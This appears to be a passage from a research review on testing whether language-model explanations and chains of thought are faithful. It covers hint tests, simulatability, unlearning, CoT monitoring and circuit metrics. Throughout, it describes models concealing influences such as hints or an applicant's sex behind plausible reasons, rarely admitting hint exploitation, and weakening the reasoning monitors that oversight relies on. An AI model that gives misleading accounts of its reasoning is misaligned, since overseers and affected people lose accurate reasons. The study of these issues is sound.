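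| Explanations | *h* | *f* | Score if 1.4% of insertions are decisive | Score if half are decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The explanations are equally informative in both columns, but the short ones score much better when decisive insertions are rare and slightly worse when they are common. For one large model on the implausible-sentence task, 1.4% of insertions were actually decisive.

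To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues prompt a model for explanations of several lengths, plot *h* against *f* for each, and measure the area under the outline of the points. An area of 0.5 means the mentions give no information about which words mattered, and an area of 1 means they identify those words perfectly. A model that could write both kinds of explanation in the table would score 0.78, no matter how rare the decisive insertions were.

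By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in every family the researchers tested. They warn that these were ordinary common-sense tasks, where an accurate model's real reason is usually a respectable one. The trend may not hold for a CV screener that relies on the word "women's", because its developers would not want it to give that reason.

Even large models' explanations can omit strange influences on their answers. Qwen 2.5 72B was asked whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. Describing the building as "greyish" moved its answer from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", meaning that the man was definitely outdoors. Its explanation was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

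All the inserted-word tests also check for mentions crudely, by looking only for the word itself. The explanation "her women's chess club played no part in this decision" would count as mentioning "women's", even if that word caused the rejection.

### From words to concepts

A CV can reveal an applicant's sex through her name, a pronoun, a club and a college, so inserting or changing one word may not show much about how her sex influences a model's answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whole concepts instead. For each concept, they compare its causal effect on the model's answer with an "explanation-implied effect", the probability that the model's explanation cites the concept as an influence on the answer. They calculate this probability for the original question and for versions in which the concept has a different value. They define faithfulness as how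 well the two kinds of effect align.

Suppose changing an applicant's experience moves the probability that the model answers "no" by 0.40, changing her sex moves it by 0.30, and changing her hobby has no effect. If the model's explanations cite experience 95% of the time, sex never, and the hobby 10% of the time, they are right about experience and the hobby but wrong about sex. An auditor would see this pattern even if each explanation sounded reasonable.

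The approach requires deciding which concepts a text contains, rewriting the text consistently, and judging whether an explanation cites each concept. Language models can do this work, but they make mistakes. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the method to breast cancer records, some of the rewritten records described medically inconsistent patients.

### Relying on the same inputs

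Parcalabescu and Frank introduced a measure called CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. It tests whether the same words in the input drive both the answer and the explanation, without editing the input to provoke a different answer.

It starts by estimating each input word's Shapley value for the answer from a random sample of word combinations. It then divides each value *φ*ⱼ by the sum of the absolute values, Σ|*φ*ᵢ|, to give the word's share of the influence. The same calculation for each word of the explanation gives a set of shares every time, which CC-SHAP averages. With *a*ⱼ for the shares behind the answer and *e*ⱼ for those behind the explanation, the score is the cosine similarity

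Σ *a*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / (√Σ*a*ⱼ² · √Σ*e*ⱼ²),

which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, suppose "women's", "experience" and "chess" have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the answer, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the explanation. The score is 0.40, while identical shares would score 1.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families. On three of their five tasks, the models' average scores for explanations written after the answer lay between −0.19 and 0.25, so the two sets of shares had little in common. Models trained for chat generally did better than those without that training, and model size had no clear effect. The calculation took about four minutes per example.

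Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if its shares are similar to the answer's. This is doubtful, because a model can rely on a word while writing an explanation for reasons unrelated to what the explanation says. To write "her experience falls short", the screener may rely on "women's" to choose the pronoun "her". If "women's" also drove the rejection, this overlap raises the explanation's CC-SHAP score even though the explanation hides the real reason. A true statement that the chess club made no difference has to draw on the chess club, which the answer did not, and this lowers the score. The applicant will rely on the explanation's meaning, which CC-SHAP does not require anyone to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as an advantage.

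### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to tests that compare only a model's outputs also applies to the inserted-word tests. A model could use entirely different parameters to answer and to explain, yet produce outputs that are consistent with each other. Their example is "sleeper agents", models that seem consistent but have hidden behaviour. In their view, existing tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They say the same of CC-SHAP, though they think it comes a step closer to the model's inner workings.

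Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input changes the output, the model's reasoning does depend on that input in that context. An explanation can reflect this dependence or fail to. They add that looking inside the network does not guarantee a better test. One method that searched a model's internal activations for knowledge often found unrelated features instead. They suggest that a robust assessment may need both kinds of test.

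The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. If self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, failing a sound test of it is evidence of unfaithfulness, and Atanasova and colleagues never claimed that passing proved an explanation faithful. The remaining disagreement is about how to read an explanation. "I rejected her because she has only two years' experience" can be read as a claim about what the answer depends on, which experiments on the inputs can test. If it is read as an account of the steps inside the network, the objection holds, because these experiments are not enough. But Parcalabescu and Frank concede that even with access to the network's internals, it is unclear how much the parameters behind the answer and the explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

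### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's output. It suits free text because the observer can use anything the explanation says, including conditions and exceptions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score how much the explanation improves the predictions, using normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

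NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means every prediction is right with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanation makes predictions worse.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six contain records, such as those of patients, employees and bank customers. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains trolley problems in which a car must hit one of two groups. They turned each record into a short text with a question that had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation in random order, so some explanations came before the answer.

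For the six sets of records, the researchers paired each question with a related one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. There were 1,000 pairs per dataset and 7,000 in all. Five other language models, called predictors, received the original question, the model's answer and the related question. They then predicted the model's answer to the related question, both with and without the explanation. The researchers used real records because made-up changes can produce patients who could not exist. They kept the paired records similar because an explanation of one case gives little information about a very different one.

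The table gives the results for ten of the models. The last column is the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
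| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Over all 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and every model's explanations helped on average. Size made a clear difference only among small models. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, but it levelled off after 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3 and showed no pattern in the commercial models. This fits the upward trend that Siegel and colleagues found if explanations improve only up to a modest level of ability. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, however, *Walk the Talk?* found that larger models did worse.

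### Explanations that mislead everyone

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. In one trolley problem, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle and killed the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

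The 5% to 15% figure probably overstates how often explanations mislead, because it counts every case in which all the predictors were wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some of the models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, and no explanation could let a predictor anticipate those perfectly. When the researchers sampled two models repeatedly, the highest achievable NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. This variation in answers leaves most of the shortfall in the two models' scores unexplained.

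The researchers also looked for signs that explanations concealed models' use of sensitive characteristics. On the income data, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age differed between the two questions than when they didn't. This is only limited reassurance, because if sex rarely affected a model's income predictions, there was little to conceal. On Moral Machines, whose questions directly involve sensitive choices, average NSG was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes data. All the Gemma models had negative scores on Moral Machines, so their explanations made the predictors worse.

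### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG than the replacements.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited several factors, including low pay, a junior position, age and education. The related question described an employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors got the answer right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

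The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. The consistent advantage of models' own explanations over borrowed ones supports this, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so borrowed explanations provided almost 90% of the gain, and the share was even higher in the other families. The explanations could still be faithful, since models that decide in similar ways could accurately explain each other's answers, but most of a high NSG is not evidence of self-knowledge.

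The experiment does not establish the paper's further claim that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The borrowed explanations came from other models, which were explaining their own answers and had not studied this model's behaviour. An outsider who had seen thousands of this model's answers might explain its behaviour better than they did.

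### What the score depends on

Explanations helped weaker predictors more. Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. These gains correspond to NSG values of about 34% and 23%, so a tester can get a higher score by choosing a weaker predictor. The predictors mostly agreed on which models' explanations were better, which makes comparisons between models more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

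Part of the gain came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. Without an explanation, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, compared with 20.4% when it had an explanation. A general warning that answers often stay the same might have produced some of that improvement. The researchers didn't test such a warning, which would be a useful baseline.

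NSG also depends on which related questions are used. For Qwen 3 32B, it fell as the researchers allowed more features to differ from the original question. Most of the evidence comes from short, tidy records with two possible answers, and a method for open-ended text doesn't yet exist. On a set of written questions about social stereotypes, the two models the researchers tested scored only 9.4% and 2.9%.

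Even with a perfect set of questions, an explanation can be faithful without improving predictions. Suppose the screener rejects the applicant because the post requires five years' experience and she has two, and gives that as its reason. An observer who had already guessed this learns nothing, so NSG is zero even though the explanation is true. NSG measures how much an explanation adds to what the observer already knows, so a low score is weak evidence that the explanation is false.

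A false explanation can also score well. Suppose the screener responds to the names of clubs but writes that it responds to the applicant's college. If women's clubs and women's colleges usually appear on the same CVs, many of the related CVs will differ in both, and a predictor who believes the explanation will be right about them. Related cases drawn from real data preserve such correlations. An auditor can isolate the club's effect by changing only the club, as the inserted-word tests would, but the resulting CV may be one that the screener would rarely receive.

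## Reasoning a language model writes before answering

Suppose the CV screener writes, "The post asks for five years' experience. She has two. So the answer is no," and then outputs "no". A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own, so the reasoning is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. A chain of thought may therefore help to make the decision, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

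Writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that a language model's answer depends on it. When a model assesses a CV, for example, the CV is still part of the input, so information can pass straight from the CV to the answer. Many researchers nevertheless treat the written reasoning as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that build chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also present them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

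People who call a chain of thought faithful may mean dependence (the answer would change if the text changed), disclosure (the text mentions whatever in the input influenced the answer), or monitorability (a reader of the text can predict the model's behaviour or detect a problem in it). A chain of thought can have one of these properties without another. If the word "women's" leads the screener to write about missing experience, and that sentence then leads to the "no", the answer depends on the text, but the text omits the word's influence.

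### Changing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the answers of a model with 175 billion parameters depended on the reasoning it wrote first. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. The chains averaged four sentences. They then altered the chains in four ways and had the model answer again.

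| Change to the text | Fault it tests for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence | The answer was fixed before the reasoning ended | Large differences between tasks |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there | The answer ignores what the text says | Large differences between tasks |
| Have a language model reword it | The wording carries information that readers can't see | Accuracy hardly changed |
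| Replace it with rows of dots | The extra computation improves the answer, whatever the text says | Dots did not raise accuracy |

The model's answer to one question clearly depended on its written reasoning. In that question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model got 6%, which wasn't among the choices, so it picked 4.67%.

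For each dataset, Lanham and colleagues calculated roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
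| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning made almost no difference on the easy science questions because the model could nearly always answer them without it. The logic problems show that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy.

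On seven of the eight datasets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The test does not establish this, because a model that can add two numbers without writing anything will keep its answer when a tester removes the working, even if the working describes the calculation correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises the possibility that the measure partly reflects how good the model is at the task. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that reasoning written after the answer was settled can still be faithful.

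The altered texts are also unusual inputs, like the CVs with missing words in a removal test. This may be why accuracy on some datasets fell slightly with long rows of dots. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that these tests often do no better than a random baseline at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

### Unlearning a sentence

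If a tester deletes "metals conduct electricity" from a model's reasoning, the model may still supply that fact from its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the weights. For each sentence in the reasoning, they briefly retrain a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable, while penalising changes to its output on other reasoning. They then have the copy answer the question without writing any reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the original reasoning as faithful.

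The retraining could damage the model in general, so they also tested each copy on 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, 95% to 99.5% of its answers to those questions stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Across four small models and four datasets, this method counted between 22% and 71% of chains as faithful. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it gave a higher figure than inserting a mistake into the text did, which suggests that editing the text can underestimate faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues regard their own figures as a lower bound, because the retraining may fail to remove the knowledge or the model may reach the same answer another way.

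Some of the figures could also be too high. The last sentence of a chain often states the answer, so making that sentence less probable may directly lower the answer's probability. A chain passes if any one of its sentences does. If each retraining had a 3% chance of changing the answer for unrelated reasons, a chain of five sentences would pass by chance about 14% of the time. This risk is probably greater when the sentence and the question share a topic.

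Tutek and colleagues' method tests something slightly different from the text-editing tests. They include only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and they measure the effect on the answer it gives without reasoning. A positive result suggests that the sentence states something the model relies on, but it doesn't show that the model used the written sentence.

They also asked people to rate how well individual sentences supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those sentences, so readers were poor at identifying the sentences that affected the answer.

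### Slipping a hint into the question

None of these tests can reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. To find such an omission, a tester has to introduce the influence, as in the inserted-word test. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) with sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The feature changed the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

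The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says the design holds the reasoning approximately constant, so the feature must have affected the answer in some way other than through the reasoning. The model's failure to mention the feature doesn't quite establish this, because the feature may also have changed which arguments the model wrote. In either case, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned about the feature.

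Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a particular answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, the score is the share in which the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail did not indicate openness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

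Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the five kinds of hint that add text to the question. For one column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the other, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to three other language models.

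| Hint | What the prompt claims | Answers that moved to the hint | Admitted, according to Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to the search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
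| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models' written reasoning mentioned the influence of social cues, such as an expert's opinion, less often than the influence of leaked answers. This is worrying for the CV screener, since a recruiter's opinion in the prompt is more like an expert's opinion than a leaked answer.

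Some of the unadmitted cases may not involve any influence, because a model can change its answer by chance when a prompt changes. Another hint, which added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list, shifted 186 of 5,976 answers to the target. That is about 3%, which gives a rough upper estimate of chance switching. The consistency hint shifted only 11%, so more than a quarter of those switches could be accidental, and a report of no influence would be correct in those cases.

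### Who decides whether the text admits it?

The choice of judge has a much larger effect. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. The overall score was 74.4% with the phrase search alone, 82.6% with the search and three models, and 69.7% with Sonnet 4. The table gives the scores for seven of the 12 models.

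| Model | Phrase search | Search and three models | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by one method and seventh by another. Much of the disagreement arises because mentioning a hint is different from stating that it affected the answer. For the professor's opinion, the phrase search and three models counted 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet 4 did not, and Sonnet 4 counted only two as faithful that they did not. A model might write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then choose B with a weak argument. The phrase search would count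 that as disclosure. But the tester knows that the answer changed to B when the professor's opinion was added, so the text may have misled its reader.

Young concludes that scores from studies that used different judges are not comparable. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. Young also used more explicit hints and may have tested a different version of the model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the judge.

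Tests with wrong hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct hint may need no comment because, unlike a misleading one, it doesn't conflict with the rest of the model's reasoning.

People who see only the final reply learn even less. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, but a short reply that names an option leaves out nearly everything, so the count alone does not show suppression. Still, a recruiter who reads only the screener's reply could miss most of these influences.

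### Silence about a hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains that the hint test counts as unfaithful and replaces each one with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the chain, so the paper counts the chain as faithful.

This is a fair objection to calling such a chain irrelevant to the answer, but it doesn't show that the chain discloses the reasons for the answer. Suppose the word "women's" makes the screener write that two years' experience is too little, when it would not have written this about a man with the same CV. Replacing that sentence with dots might well change the "no", but the sentence would still mislead the applicant about why she was rejected. The two tests give different results here because they check different claims, and both results could be correct.

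An omission isn't always misleading, since no text can list every influence on an answer, and a reader wouldn't want it to. The hint test is most informative when it uses an influence that people would object to, such as an applicant's sex or a leaked answer key.

### Reasoning that is informative but incomplete

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But its experiments suggest that the text might still hold enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even without full disclosure.

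METR compares the reasoning a model writes before answering to a scratchpad, which the model can use when a task involves planning or many steps in sequence. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, because the hint requires no working. A complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing. If the model needs the text to do the task, the text has to contain much of the working.

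PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness* briefly summarizes a study in which METR replicated and modified evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The models' reasoning was almost always faithful when using a clue required complex reasoning. METR also built a detector that identified with high accuracy when a model had used a clue, even if the chain of thought was unfaithful. Such detection is possible in principle because the text can contain signs of an unstated influence, such as a sudden jump to an unsupported answer.

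The results of Lanham and colleagues partly support this argument, since the model's answers depended most on its written reasoning in algebra, where it did badly without it. But the argument gives little reassurance about CV screening, because rejecting someone over one word takes no planning or intermediate results, so the model doesn't need to write that step down. The reasoning would therefore be more informative about elaborate misbehaviour than about simple prejudice.

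For developers, this weakens the claim that faithfulness has to come first. They can use incomplete or even misleading text to catch dangerous behaviour, provided that a monitor reading it detects the behaviour reliably. They still need to define a score for the monitor and test it before anyone trusts it, but the score doesn't have to measure faithfulness. The rejected applicant, however, can't run a detector on thousands of other decisions, so she needs the text to state the real reason.

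### Measuring monitorability

To score monitorability, a tester needs cases where she already knows what the model did. For example, she could resubmit 1,000 rejected CVs with "women's" changed to "men's" and find that the answer changes for 100 of them. A monitor then reads the model's original reasoning and flags the cases where the word seems to have affected the answer. Suppose it flags 80 of the 100 and also 90 of the other 900. It has caught 80% of the discriminatory rejections, but only 47% of its 170 flags are correct. The score has to count false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that flagged every case would get a perfect score.

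The result depends on both the text and the monitor. A better monitor might find signs that a weaker one missed, so two models can be compared only with the same monitor and the same tasks. The score also applies only to the behaviour tested. For example, reasoning that reveals sex discrimination might reveal nothing about a preference for certain colleges. A related approach is normalised simulatability gain, which measures how much an explanation improves predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached the same conclusions with this measure whether it used chains of thought or explanations written for the user.

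Researchers from several competing companies and the UK AI Security Institute called this kind of monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Later results from OpenAI give some support for calling it fragile. OpenAI's earlier research tracked two training runs and found little loss of monitorability on average. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, however, the chains became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

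The decline was clearer in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools. That seems sensible, but the monitoring will probably miss more misaligned behaviour to the extent that it relies on the model's reasoning.

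### What Anthropic's system cards say

According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The paper attributes this to a vanishing signal. The hint test can score only the answers that a hint has changed, so it has fewer answers to score as models improve. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 5,000 and the reasoning mentions the hint in five of those cases, the score is 25%, but three more mentions would raise it to 40%. Some signal remains, because newer Claude models still switch to some wrong answers that a hint suggests.

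By 2026 the wording had become more positive. Anthropic writes of Claude Opus 4.8 that "its verbalized reasoning is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is useful because a monitor can act on a stated plan only if the model tends to follow it. But doing what it has written is a weaker property than disclosing why. A screener that writes "she lacks experience, so the answer is no" and then outputs "no" has behaved as its reasoning indicated, even if the word "women's" determined the answer.

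An Anthropic risk report discusses reasoning faithfulness as part of its case that a model could not undermine the company's own assessment of the model's alignment. Outsiders will often find faithfulness difficult to check because several of the newest commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, an auditor can't tell whether the full reasoning did.

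## Explanations of a network's internal parts

Written reasoning can leave out what happened inside the network, so some researchers try to describe its internal parts directly. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, explains a behaviour by identifying the components that produce it and what each one does. For example, researchers might claim that a few components of the CV screener detect the word "women's" and pass that information to the output.

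Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each piece of text and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP processes the information at each position. A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that supposedly accounts for a behaviour.

Researchers test such a claim with ablation, which replaces a part's activity with something uninformative while the network runs. In activation patching, the replacement is the activity that the same part produced on another input. A tester could run the screener on a CV with "men's chess club", record one head's activity, and insert it while the screener processes the same CV with "women's" instead of "men's". If the probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the head carries part of the word's effect. If nothing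 changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may have the same effect.

### A circuit that finds a name

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts the next word after a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the other one. The difference averaged 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

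Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To score the circuit, they kept these heads and replaced every other head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that a name belongs in a given place, but not which name it is. The difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

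The MLPs kept running throughout, so the 87% figure doesn't measure what the 26 heads can do alone. The model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues define three criteria. Let *F*(*M*) be the average difference for the whole model and *F*(*C*) the average for the circuit, and let ∖ mean "without".

| Criterion | What it requires | Measure | Result |
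|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit performs like the whole model | \|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)\| is small | 0.46 |
| Completeness | They still perform alike after losing any set *K* of the circuit's parts | \|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)\| is small for every *K* | Up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Every part *v* matters, at least once some other parts *K* are gone | \|*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)\| is large for some *K* | At least 1% of 3.56 for every part |

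Completeness is necessary because networks contain backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the name, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit without those backups could be faithful but would be incomplete, since removing the main copying heads would severely reduce the circuit's performance but hardly affect the model's. The three-word screener had the same problem with two mentions of "women's".

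A simpler circuit, with no backup heads and none of the heads that push against the right name, differed from the whole model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete. However, the full circuit also failed the hardest test, in which a search for the most revealing set *K* found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect.

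Minimality is a weak requirement if 1% is enough to pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Why the score depends on the procedure

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the name circuit with small changes to the original procedure.

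| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Cut the connections outside the circuit instead of replacing whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activity from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Replace activity at every position in the text, including those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

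A score over 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This complicates the original result, because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. Cutting the other connections is therefore the most direct test of their claim, but the 87% they reported came from replacing whole heads.

The order of averaging matters because some sentences have very small differences. Suppose the model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 89% of the model's, but the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, average 137.5%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

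The choice of replacement also changes what the circuit has to do. Replacing activity with an average preserves the information that the next word should be a name, but replacing it with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must then include the parts that work it out. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a set of sentences without specifying the ablation. They showed this on tiny networks built to run a known program, where three automatic methods seemed to miss part of the right circuit. All three found it perfectly once the researchers defined it using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

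Test results also depend on whether the tester destroys information or restores it. Suppose either of two heads is enough to trigger a "no". Destroying the information in one head changes nothing, but restoring it in one head, with everything else disrupted, brings back the whole effect. If both heads are necessary, the results are reversed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore uses both interventions to distinguish these cases.

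The scores are still meaningful, because each procedure tests a definite claim. But recent results suggest that a high score can be misleading even when the procedure stays fixed. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits to make competitors of equal size, then compared the circuits' faithfulness scores with how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on new data. The circuit with the higher score sometimes did worse on new data, and some competitors outscored the known circuit while reproducing much less of the behaviour.

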